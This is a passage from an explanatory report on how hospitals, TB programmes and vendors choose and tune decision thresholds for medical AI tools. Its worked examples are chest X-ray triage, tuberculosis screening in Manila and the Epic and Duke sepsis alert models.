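| Fluid around the lung, outpatients | 0.145 → 0.009 | 46.8% → 87.2% | 10.6% → 44.0% | 86.0% → 73.5% |
| Fluid around the lung, inpatients | 0.145 → 0.033 | 76.3% → 93.5% | 40.6% → 59.1% | 83.0% → 79.0% |
| Possible pneumonia, outpatients | 0.185 → 0.044 | 53.2% → 97.9% | 18.2% → 69.9% | 79.0% → 45.5% |
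| Nodules, inpatients | 0.089 → 0.186 | 90.9% → 90.9% | 38.7% → 22.0% | 69.5% → 82.5% |

At the vendor's single threshold for fluid, the system detected about three quarters of inpatient cases but fewer than half of outpatient ones, which is a good reason to treat the groups differently. The tuned thresholds are harder to defend because, for possible pneumonia in outpatients, the system would flag seven films in ten when fewer than one in four shows the condition.

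The rule that Rudolph and colleagues present as an alternative to the Youden index is closely related to it. Let π be the prevalence, *S* the sensitivity and *F* the share of healthy patients whom the system flags. The share of all films flagged is π*S* + (1 − π)*F*. When a small rise in *S* increases this share by exactly the same amount, *F* has also risen by that amount, and the Youden index, *S* − *F*, is at its peak. The Munich method improves on the usual calculation by using the hospital's own films, but, like the index, it weights errors by prevalence. In outpatients, a missed case of fluid counts the same as about three false flags, and a missed pneumothorax the same as 39.

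A threshold tuned for one group may not suit another. Duncan, Dudman and colleagues (2026), in *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms*, studied a commercial system called qXR in Glasgow. With the vendor's thresholds, it flagged fewer than half of the films that expert radiologists thought needed urgent investigation for lung cancer. Duncan and colleagues combined its scores in a new way and set one threshold to flag 15% of films, to suit local radiologists' capacity. Their best model flagged 12.5% of other films from general practice and outpatient clinics. On a second set of films, nearly two thirds of them from inpatients, it flagged 26%, far more than a radiology department planning for 15% would have expected.

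### A lower threshold in a working clinic

The Munich and Glasgow teams tuned their thresholds on stored images. In Singapore, National Healthcare Group began using a tuned threshold in daily care at a public primary care clinic in January 2025. The software, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, labels each X-ray normal or abnormal. If an X-ray is labelled normal, the doctor can look at it and send the patient home, and a radiologist reports on it by the next day. X-rays labelled abnormal get a radiologist's report the same day. A missed abnormality can do more harm here than with Annalise, since the patient may leave with false reassurance and have to come back.

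Sim, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How threshold customisation affects the performance of a multiclass X-ray AI model*, tested the software on 816 selected X-rays from two primary care clinics and a hospital. Lowering the threshold from the default of 0.15 to 0.10 raised sensitivity from 87.3% to 93.2% and reduced specificity from about 85% (implied by the published figures) to 71.7%. About half of the X-rays were abnormal, so the lower threshold produced roughly two more false flags for each extra abnormal X-ray it found. Sim and colleagues thought this acceptable for a programme that prioritised avoiding misses, and they argue that radiologists and clinic staff must choose such thresholds together.

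Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, interviewed 20 doctors who had used the system. Over ten weeks in 2025 it labelled 410 of 587 X-rays (70%) abnormal. Doctors noticed that it tended to "overcall", and many preferred to wait for the radiologist when it flagged something. They found it most useful for normal films. Some described the programme's introduction as top-down, and one suggested asking doctors for their views beforehand. Doctors can't change the threshold during a consultation, but they can ask for an early report on a film labelled normal, or act on one labelled abnormal without waiting.

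National Healthcare Group's *Reducing Time to Clinical Decision (TCD) after Chest X-Ray in NHGP* (2025) reports that the average time from X-ray to decision fell by 12 minutes overall, by 21.7 minutes for normal films and by 5.6 for abnormal ones. The group did not have to call back more patients than before. But about one in eight of the films labelled normal had an abnormality, so the programme's safety depends heavily on the radiologist who reads every film afterwards.

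Another team in Singapore, at a national COVID-19 screening facility, had earlier made the opposite choice. It set its pneumonia detector to avoid overdiagnosis because hospital resources were scarce, according to *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* (2022). On 3,714 X-rays, the detector had a specificity of 97.1% and a sensitivity of 78.8%, so it missed about 40 of 189 pneumonia cases. Both choices are defensible, since a false positive at the height of the pandemic used up resources that other patients needed.

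Five British hospital sites have tested Annalise's software for a job like the one in Singapore, picking out normal films that can wait. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran it for a year without letting it affect care. It called 80% of 63,083 films abnormal, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35%. Flagging four films in five does little to help a radiologist decide what to read first, so most of the benefit would have to come from delaying the other fifth. Expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses, which Storey and colleagues give as 0.05% of all films. The rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, among the 12,422 films that the software called normal, which are the ones a hospital would delay.

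### How much local data a hospital needs

Local tuning can correct large errors, such as a recall rate of nearly 50% in breast screening. Finer adjustments need more confirmed cases than most hospitals have. In Munich, raising the threshold for inpatient nodules did not reduce the measured sensitivity, but only 11 patients had nodules. The system flagged ten of them at both thresholds, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 74% to 100%. Only five of the 200 outpatients had a pneumothorax, too few to show whether a lower threshold would help.

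The Scottish researchers calculated that they needed 264 cancers to measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within five percentage points. Their service finds about 150 a year. The Singapore clinic takes 300 to 450 chest X-rays a month, so it would need at least a year to collect 264 cases of a condition present in 5% of films, and the X-ray machines' software might be upgraded again in that time.

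Small samples also make it easy to tune a threshold to the quirks of the test data. The Scottish and Glasgow teams guarded against this by testing on images they had not used for tuning. Sim and colleagues chose their threshold and reported its accuracy on the same 816 films. The clinic's later results were lower, with 90.9% sensitivity and 66.9% specificity. The patients may have differed, and some of the drop could be chance, but accuracy often falls on new images when people choose a threshold because it did well on a particular set.

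A hospital can track the share of images that the software flags without waiting for diagnoses. In Scotland, a monthly check of this share would have revealed the effect of the upgrade almost at once. It would not have shown how many cancers Mia was missing, and a hospital that raised the threshold until the recall rate looked normal could have lost sensitivity without knowing. The Scottish researchers considered letting screening centres set their own thresholds but concluded that many would lack the data or the expertise. They suggest a national framework with representative datasets, which would make the threshold a decision for the health service.

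## Tuberculosis screening: health programmes set the threshold

In tuberculosis (TB) screening, the health service, charity or agency that runs the programme already sets the threshold. TB killed about 1.23 million people in 2024, and some 2.4 million of the 10.7 million who fell ill went undiagnosed or unreported, according to figures cited in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (Phillips, Galvan and colleagues, 2026). A chest X-ray can reveal the disease in people who have no symptoms, but many of the places that most need screening have few radiologists. In 2022, Adamawa State in Nigeria had two public-sector radiologists for about 4.5 million people.

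Computer-aided detection software can read the X-rays instead, giving each a score from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. People who score above the threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test, usually Xpert, which detects the bacterium's DNA. A false positive leads to an unnecessary test and some worry, while a false negative can leave someone untreated and infectious. A TB programme soon learns whether each person it flagged has the disease, but it learns almost nothing about the people it didn't flag.

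The programme usually chooses the threshold. Creswell, Vo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* that some products come with a default, which users can change with the manufacturer, while others leave the choice entirely to them. Many programmes keep the default. The default for qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, is 0.5. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* reports that this threshold was standard in AI-enabled TB screening in 2023 and 2024. Some programmes have since moved to 0.3 to find more cases.

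### What the WHO toolkit asks for

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) made a conditional recommendation, based on low-certainty evidence, that programmes may use this software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. WHO advises each programme to carry out "local calibration" and then keep monitoring the results, and does not specify a threshold itself. In this field, calibration means choosing a threshold that suits local conditions, not making the scores match observed frequencies.

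WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) explains how a programme can set its own threshold. The programme first decides where and on whom it will use the software, because a threshold for hospital patients may not suit a street campaign. It then recruits people who represent that group, X-rays them all, and gives everyone a laboratory test, whatever their score. Staff upload the scores and test results to an online tool, along with the size of the population, the prevalence of TB and the price of a test. The tool calculates sensitivity, specificity, the number of cases missed and the cost per case found for every possible threshold, and the programme then chooses a threshold. The tool also displays the Youden index, with a warning to weigh it against the programme's priorities.

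Testing everyone is expensive. To measure a sensitivity of about 70% to within five percentage points, a programme needs 323 people with confirmed TB. If 2% of the population has the disease, it must test 16,150 people to find that many. At the toolkit's assumed price of $13 a test, the tests alone would cost about $210,000. A programme with good records can instead use 323 known patients and 323 people without TB. But clinic patients tend to be sicker than those found through community screening, so their disease is easier to see and the software may look more sensitive than it will be in use.

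Creswell and colleagues, who have run or supported screening in several countries, consider such studies impractical because they take time and money, delay use of the software, and need repeating when the population or the software version changes. The Stop TB Partnership, a UN-hosted alliance, lists the full study as one of four strategies. The other three are to "set and forget" a threshold, adjust it when problems arise, or revise it repeatedly using screening data.

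### Why one number does not travel

The same score means different things in different products. In their review *Beyond overall accuracy*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that in a South African comparison of 12 products, a threshold of 0.5 gave a sensitivity of 89.1% with one product and below 50% with another.

An update to a single product can have a similar effect. In a comparison of two versions of Lunit's software, the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. If a programme had kept its old threshold, specificity would have fallen from 45.8% to 23.1%, and the software would have flagged about 770 of every 1,000 people without tuberculosis instead of 540. Preliminary figures from the Stop TB Partnership compare two versions of CAD4TB, from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, at the same scores.

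| Threshold | Version 6: sensitivity | Version 6: tests saved | Version 7: sensitivity | Version 7: tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 30% | 90% | 52% |
| 60 | 92% | 43% | 88% | 55% |
| 70 | 80% | 55% | 85% | 59% |

Version 7 is the better model because, at a threshold of 60, it saves as many tests as version 6 does at 70 and finds more of the cases. But a programme that upgraded and kept its threshold at 50 would have lost seven points of sensitivity without choosing to.

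Accuracy depends as much on the people screened as on the software. At a sensitivity of around 90%, qXR had a specificity of 62.8% in rural north-east Nigeria but only 32% to 44% among hospital patients in Lima, many of whom probably had other lung problems.

### The Philippine estimates for qXR

Marquez, Carpio and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of chest X-ray with computer-aided detection*, studied qXR in a large case-finding project in the Philippines. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. Suppose a programme would otherwise test 1,000 people, 50 of whom have TB. The higher threshold would save 170 more tests and miss about three more cases, which is roughly 60 tests saved for each additional case missed.

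Chen and colleagues call these figures "pseudo-estimates", because the project never tested most of the people who scored below the threshold. Any of them who had TB were left out of both the count of missed cases and the total number of cases. The true shares missed were therefore probably higher than 4.4% and 10.0%, since X-rays don't show every case. In a rural South African survey, expert radiologists read the X-rays of 19 of 99 people with confirmed TB as normal.

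How researchers account for untested people can change the results a great deal. In a survey in Lesotho, the estimated prevalence of TB ranged from 0.83% to 2.72% depending on the method. Chen and colleagues recommend testing everyone during validation, or testing a random sample of people with low scores and adjusting the results for the sampling. Testing a sample would cost far less, but few people with low scores have TB, so even a fairly large sample might contain only a handful of cases.

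### Manila: from 25 to 28 to 32

Tondo, the largest district of Manila, has more than 650,000 people, about a third of them in extreme poverty. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) began screening there in May 2022 with an X-ray machine in a truck, inviting anyone aged 15 or over. At first a radiologist on site decided who needed a laboratory test. MSF and its research centre, Epicentre, then introduced version 7 of CAD4TB and worked out a cheaper way to set the threshold than the WHO study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes this work.

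The team based the threshold on the radiologists' referral rate. The radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, so the team ran those 641 X-rays through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03. They set the threshold slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases at the start. They matched the old referral rate so that staff would accept the software, but this did not show that the radiologists' rate had been right or that the software would pick the same people.

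The laboratory could take 30 referrals a day from the software, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. After two weeks at a threshold of 25, it had referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%). At a threshold of 28 it would have referred 29 (33%), so the team moved to 28. The sample was small, and the true referral rate at 25 could have been from about 28% to 48%. But a referral rate is easy to check again, and at 28 it stayed between 32% and 34% for months.

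In July 2023 the team raised the threshold to 32, this time after looking at test results. Only 1.5% of samples from people scoring 28 to 31 were positive, compared with 3.5% for scores of 32 to 35.

| Threshold in use | People screened | Referred by the software | Positive tests | Yield per person screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 392 | 4.9% |
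| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 239 | 4.2% |

The programme found 633 cases. Carnimeo and colleagues give the total screened as 14,739 and the overall yield as 4.3%, although the three groups add up to 13,740. The team calculated that raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would have missed only seven of 340 cases, so most of the fall in yield from 4.9% to 4.2% must have another cause, such as chance or a change in who came to the truck.

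That count is more reliable than the Philippine qXR figures because the programme had tested nearly everyone who scored 28 or more. The team could therefore see how many tuberculosis cases each higher threshold would have missed.

| Threshold | Tests | Cases found | Cases missed, compared with 28 | Tests saved per extra case missed, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – | – |
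| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 | 57 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 | 30 |
| 50 | 854 | 291 | 49 | 17 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 88 | 6 |

The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 26% of these cases, which the team considered unacceptable. Their discussion gives 15.5%, but that counts only the cases lost between thresholds of 50 and 60. Raising the threshold from 32 to 34 would have avoided 30 tests for each additional case missed. By stopping at 32, the programme in effect judged that finding one more case was worth 30 tests but not 57.

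There is much less evidence for scores below 28. People with a long cough, fever, weight loss, night sweats or blood in their sputum gave a sample whatever their score, but about half of people with TB have no symptoms. Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. These figures can't both be correct for the same group of patients, because raising the threshold can't increase sensitivity. Neither figure includes people with TB who had no symptoms and a low score.

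The team also interviewed ten health workers who used the software and five managers and officials from MSF and the national TB programme. Some health workers lost confidence when the software did not flag an X-ray that looked abnormal to them, and one put their confidence at 70 out of 100. Seeing the programme's results and knowing that the threshold could change helped restore their confidence. Staff accepted that any method would miss some people, and expected to find them later if their symptoms persisted. One staff member wanted to test people below the threshold too, but added that "it uses resources, so maybe not".

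Carnimeo and colleagues describe no role for residents in choosing the threshold. Phillips and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had been through the screening and held group discussions with 19 community leaders, who had mixed views on how far to trust the technology. Phillips and colleagues also report that, under the new routine, the radiologist read only the X-rays that scored above the threshold. People with low scores and no symptoms went home without anyone checking their X-rays for signs of TB.

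### Rationing by laboratory capacity

Setting the threshold by what the laboratory can handle seems to ration diagnosis. Two people with identical X-rays could get different referral decisions because a testing machine broke down between their visits. The programme may also stop asking for a bigger laboratory, since limiting referrals prevents the backlog that would show one is needed.

One reply is that any threshold rations diagnosis. Chen and colleagues describe the choice as a resource-allocation policy, and the radiologists in Tondo also sent nearly two thirds of people home without a test. Ignoring the limit might not help patients. Many people in Tondo move often for work, and staff warned that if results were slow, patients would be gone before anyone could treat them.

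The reply is right, but it doesn't justify any particular limit. The limit in Manila wasn't fixed, because the project bought two more testing machines and hired technicians. Referrals were already below the 35% ceiling when the team moved the threshold to 32, so it chose efficiency over finding a few more cases. At $13 each, the 402 tests for scores between 28 and 32 would have cost about $5,200, or roughly $750 for each of the seven cases. That may seem cheap for a disease that kills nearly half of untreated people.

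A better defence of the higher threshold is that those tests could be used on other people. About 17% of tests on people scoring above 32 were positive, so 402 tests on newly screened people with scores in that range would find about 70 cases instead of seven. This requires the truck to screen more people, which it seems to have done. The published counts imply that it screened roughly 1,070 people a month at a threshold of 28 and 1,500 at 32, while the software's referrals rose only from about 350 a month to 370. Cases found rose from about 52 a month to 64. The study doesn't show that the new threshold made the faster screening possible, but the laboratory would have found it harder to keep up without it.

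### Whose tuberculosis a single threshold misses

Rationing by score also favours people whose disease shows clearly on an X-ray, and HIV can make TB harder to see. In a pooled analysis, sensitivity was about 13 percentage points lower in people with HIV for older versions of CAD4TB and qXR, but not clearly lower for Lunit's software. Some studies have also found lower sensitivity in women, though the pattern varies between products and places. In one, CAD4TB detected 98% of cases in men and 88% in women.

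People who have had TB before face the opposite error, a false positive, because old scars resemble active disease. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR's specificity in South Africa was 87.3% in people with no previous TB and 37.3% in people with previous TB. Where tests are scarce, these false positives use up tests that could have gone to people with fainter signs. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce false positives but miss more of the faint cases.

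The evidence for separate thresholds as a remedy is modest. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* covers 52,835 people screened with qXR in Uganda. People who scored 0.5 or more were older than those who scored below 0.1 (median age 51, compared with 35) and more likely to be men (60%, compared with 43%). Setting thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. Each extra group also needs its own confirmed cases. WHO calculates that a programme that wanted a separate threshold for people with HIV would need 323 people with TB and 323 without it in each of the HIV-positive and HIV-negative groups.

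WHO recommends going straight to laboratory tests for people with HIV who have symptoms or are seriously ill, and Chen and colleagues argue that a low AI score should never delay those tests. The threshold then no longer applies to the patients for whom it works worst, provided the programme knows who they are. In Tondo, Carnimeo and colleagues had no reliable data on HIV or diabetes, so they couldn't check whether cases were missed more often in people with either condition.

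## Sepsis alerts: hospitals set the threshold

In Manila, laboratory capacity limited how low the threshold could go. For sepsis alerts, the limit is how many warnings nurses and doctors can check. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses.

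Many American hospitals look for sepsis with software from Epic Systems, whose electronic health records were in use at 56% of the country's hospitals and health systems in 2021. The Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, combines vital signs, laboratory results and other data from a patient's record into a score updated every 15 minutes. Epic suggests a range of thresholds. Each hospital then picks the score at which an alert appears, as MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* explains.

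### A threshold of 6 at Michigan Medicine

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's range. Its researchers then checked the model against 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in 2021. They called the study the first independent validation of the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, while Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents.

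| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalisations and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the 6,971 hospitalisations it flagged, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Although specificity was 83%, false alerts far outnumbered correct ones because there were 14 hospitalisations without sepsis for every one with it.

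Epic had built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Its definition of sepsis explains much of the gap. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The original model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

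An alert helps most when nobody has started treatment. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. It missed 1,709 others with sepsis, of whom 60% were treated promptly anyway, so about 680 received neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged about 21% of the patients whose treatment was late. This is little better than random flagging, because the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations.

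### Eight, 15 or 109 patients per case

Reports of the Michigan study give three figures for the work needed to find one case of sepsis. The lowest is eight, which comes from dividing the table's 6,971 flagged hospitalisations by the 843 cases found. For this figure, each hospitalisation counts once, however often the score rises, and a flag counts as a success if sepsis occurs at any later point in the stay.

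The highest figure, 109, applies if clinicians reassess a patient every time the score exceeds 6 and count only sepsis that begins within the next four hours. One patient can then need many assessments, and an alert two days before sepsis begins counts as false. The trade publication Healthcare Innovation also gives a figure of 15 for a hospital that alerts only once per patient, when the score first exceeds 6. The figure of eight seems to be based on the same rule, and the article doesn't explain why its own figure is nearly twice as high.

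A hospital deciding whom to put on a watchlist can reasonably use the lowest figure, but 109 is more realistic for a nurse who has to assess the patient at every alert. In a podcast interview quoted by MedCity News, San Francisco physician Anand Habib described a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. Warnings of possible sepsis appeared two or three times a day, and Habib thought they distressed the nurses, who kept wondering whether they were failing the patient.

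### What a different threshold could have repaired

Epic objected that the study left out the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that a threshold of 6 was relatively low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses better. In its statement to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company presented the 183 late-treated patients as a success, because the model might have prompted earlier treatment. It added that customers can see the full formula.

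Epic is right that the best threshold depends on who receives the alert. A brief check by a nurse whose job is to look for deteriorating patients does less harm than interrupting a doctor during other work, so *H* is smaller and the threshold can be lower. But changing the threshold only selects a different point on the model's ROC curve, and that curve was poor.

A rough calculation shows that a different threshold could have made little difference. The first and last rows below assume that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. The middle row gives Michigan's actual results.

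| Threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 80% | about 23,200 | 8% |
| 6 | 33% | 6,128 | 12% |
| Much higher | 10% | about 1,400 | 15% |

Raising the threshold would have helped staff by making alerts rarer, but about 85% of them would still have been false, and the model would have missed nine cases in ten. Lowering it enough to catch most cases would have flagged about two thirds of all hospitalisations. A model with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 could have found about 80% of cases with the same number of false alerts as Michigan had at a threshold of 6.

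Epic later faced the opposite complaint, when another study found that its model missed more cases and gave later warnings than simpler scoring systems. The company replied in Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*) that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers did, and that "each organization chooses the threshold score". Both of Epic's replies are correct about the direction of the trade-off, but they don't address the finding that the model separated patients poorly at Michigan, which no hospital could fix by changing the threshold.

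### The same threshold at other hospitals

Harris Health, a public system in Houston, switched on the original model in December 2022 with a threshold of 6. Epic recommended this value, according to Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The alert interrupted physicians and nurses when they opened a patient's chart, although Epic had said in 2021 that a higher threshold would be more appropriate for these users.

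In 2023, the alert appeared in 4.9% of encounters (7,183 of 145,885) at Harris Health's two emergency departments. Over the whole hospital stay, sensitivity was 41.5% and positive predictive value was 31.4%. Both were higher than at Michigan, and the alert flagged a much smaller share of patients, so the same threshold gave a very different operating point. The groups aren't directly comparable, because the Harris Health figures cover everyone who came to the emergency departments and use a different definition of sepsis.

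In half of the 2,253 encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. When Ostermayer and colleagues counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, positive predictive value fell to 7.6% and sensitivity to 14.7%. That sensitivity leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alert fell outside the window, and counting them as misses would reduce it to about 10%. The six-hour figures are uncertain because the paper reports 550 cases in this window in one place and 1,126 in another.

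Differences between hospitals also affect how well the model ranks patients. Researchers analysed more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022 and found that the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions. The University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* suggests this is because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very ill patients. Hospitals with many such patients may therefore need the warnings most but get the least accurate ones. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the available studies and found an area under the curve of 0.65, with thresholds of 5, 6 and 8 in use.

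### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

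Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. To compare the systems, they found the score cutoff at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Area under the curve | Score giving 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
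| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

This is an improvement over the old version, which ran silently on the same patients and had areas under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. But even with local tuning, the same score does not mean the same thing at every hospital, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss far more cases than Emory does.

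The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour of care unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, a threshold of 14 catches about 42% of cases there.

The estimated workload still depends on the time window. Over a whole hospital stay, staff would evaluate four to eight alerts for each correct one. The range rises to 21 to 35 if only sepsis in the next 12 hours counts, and to 24 to 69 if only the next four hours count. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce their number, but Wong and colleagues found that most of the remaining alerts would still be false.

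Silencing alerts can also hide an important one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version without local tuning in 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. It used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a hospital's first evaluation. In Wong and colleagues' study, that threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems.

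At the Boston hospitals, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases, with six false alerts for every true one when each patient counted once. When Tuttle and colleagues looked at the scores hour by hour, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, and the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Counting each patient once, the usual method, makes a model look more accurate partly because patients without sepsis tend to go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alert. With an eight-hour silence after each alert, the area fell to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often had an early alert, and the silence then suppressed the alert closer to onset.

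### What counts as a case

Before choosing a threshold, a hospital has to decide which definition of sepsis to use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained version of the model at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians its alerts. The same 198,494 encounters contained 5,832 cases of sepsis under the definition most common in research, 3,881 under one for public health surveillance, and 2,366 under the one used for hospital quality reporting. The model's area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

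With the research definition, a statistical rule similar to the Youden index, which balances sensitivity and specificity, gave a threshold of 9. The model would then catch 82% of cases and flag 21% of all encounters, with a positive predictive value of 11%. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the rule gave a threshold of 18, which would catch 69% of cases and flag 36% of patients. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the alerts were correct. They also found that the new version was about as accurate before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures as it was overall. They cite an earlier analysis in which the original model's area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only scores from before treatment.

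The research definition counts a patient as a case only if someone orders cultures and antibiotics, so it misses sepsis that nobody treats. An alert can also lead a doctor to order both, and a doubtful alert may then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, although the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived. In the silent test at Mass General Brigham, no clinician saw the scores, so they couldn't influence what doctors ordered.

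A more accurate alert may not improve patients' outcomes, and Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model did. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues consider the study prone to bias, because hospitals that look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment is no better.

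### Sepsis tools the FDA has authorised

The FDA has authorised some sepsis software as medical devices, and the manufacturers set the cut-offs. The first such AI tool, authorised in 2024, was Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. It assesses patients once, after a doctor has ordered a blood culture, and assigns them to one of four risk categories. *Recent advances in early screening and diagnosis of sepsis* reports an area under the curve of 0.81 in external validation. Because a clinician must already suspect sepsis, the tool produces fewer needless warnings than one that monitors every patient, but it can't find patients whose sepsis nobody suspects.

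In April 2026 the FDA cleared a tool from Bayesian Health that monitors all patients and shows a single flag, "Sepsis Risk High". The company tested it on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Physicians helped decide which patients had sepsis, and the flag matched those decisions in 79.4% of encounters with sepsis and 89.5% of those without. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) lists an acceptance criterion of more than 80% for the lower end of both confidence intervals. The FDA cleared the tool even though it missed this target for sepsis cases, where the interval ran from 74.2% to 84.6%.

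Only 11.7% of its individual flags were correct, at a sepsis rate of about 3%. This resembles Michigan's 12%, but the Michigan figure counts each hospitalisation once and comes from a group in which sepsis was more than twice as common. An earlier study of the system that includes this tool reported 18% lower mortality when doctors responded to its alerts promptly, according to Medical Device Network. Patients whose doctors respond quickly may differ in other ways from other patients, so the study doesn't show that the software caused the whole difference.

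### How Duke set its threshold

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own model, Sepsis Watch, and began using it in the emergency department in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital did it. An earlier warning system at the hospital had caused considerable alarm fatigue without improving outcomes, and the new team of doctors, nurses, statisticians and IT leaders wanted to avoid repeating that.

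The team first decided who would receive the alerts. Emergency staff already had too many, so the team chose the rapid response nurses, who work throughout the hospital. A nurse reviews each high-risk patient on a tablet or phone and calls the emergency physician. Patients go on the treatment list only after the physician agrees. Clinical leaders prioritized positive predictive value, and the hospital agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. The model ran silently for three months while the team examined how many alerts different thresholds would produce, and clinicians reviewed 50 cases to check the chosen threshold.

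A limit of four alerts an hour is generous for a department with about 200 visits a day. Like the referral limit in Manila, it is based on staff capacity, not on an estimate of how many false alerts are worth accepting for one earlier diagnosis. The people who would handle the alerts helped set the limit, which is an advantage. Sendak and colleagues list no patients among the team's members, although patients bear the harm of a missed case or needless antibiotics.

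The hospital also set up a governance committee for the system. Duke had designed the software as decision support, not as a diagnostic device, so the hospital could revise it without the FDA application that IDx-DR's maker must file. During development, the first version let nurses "snooze" a patient for 12 hours, and the second removed that option so that every patient stayed visible.

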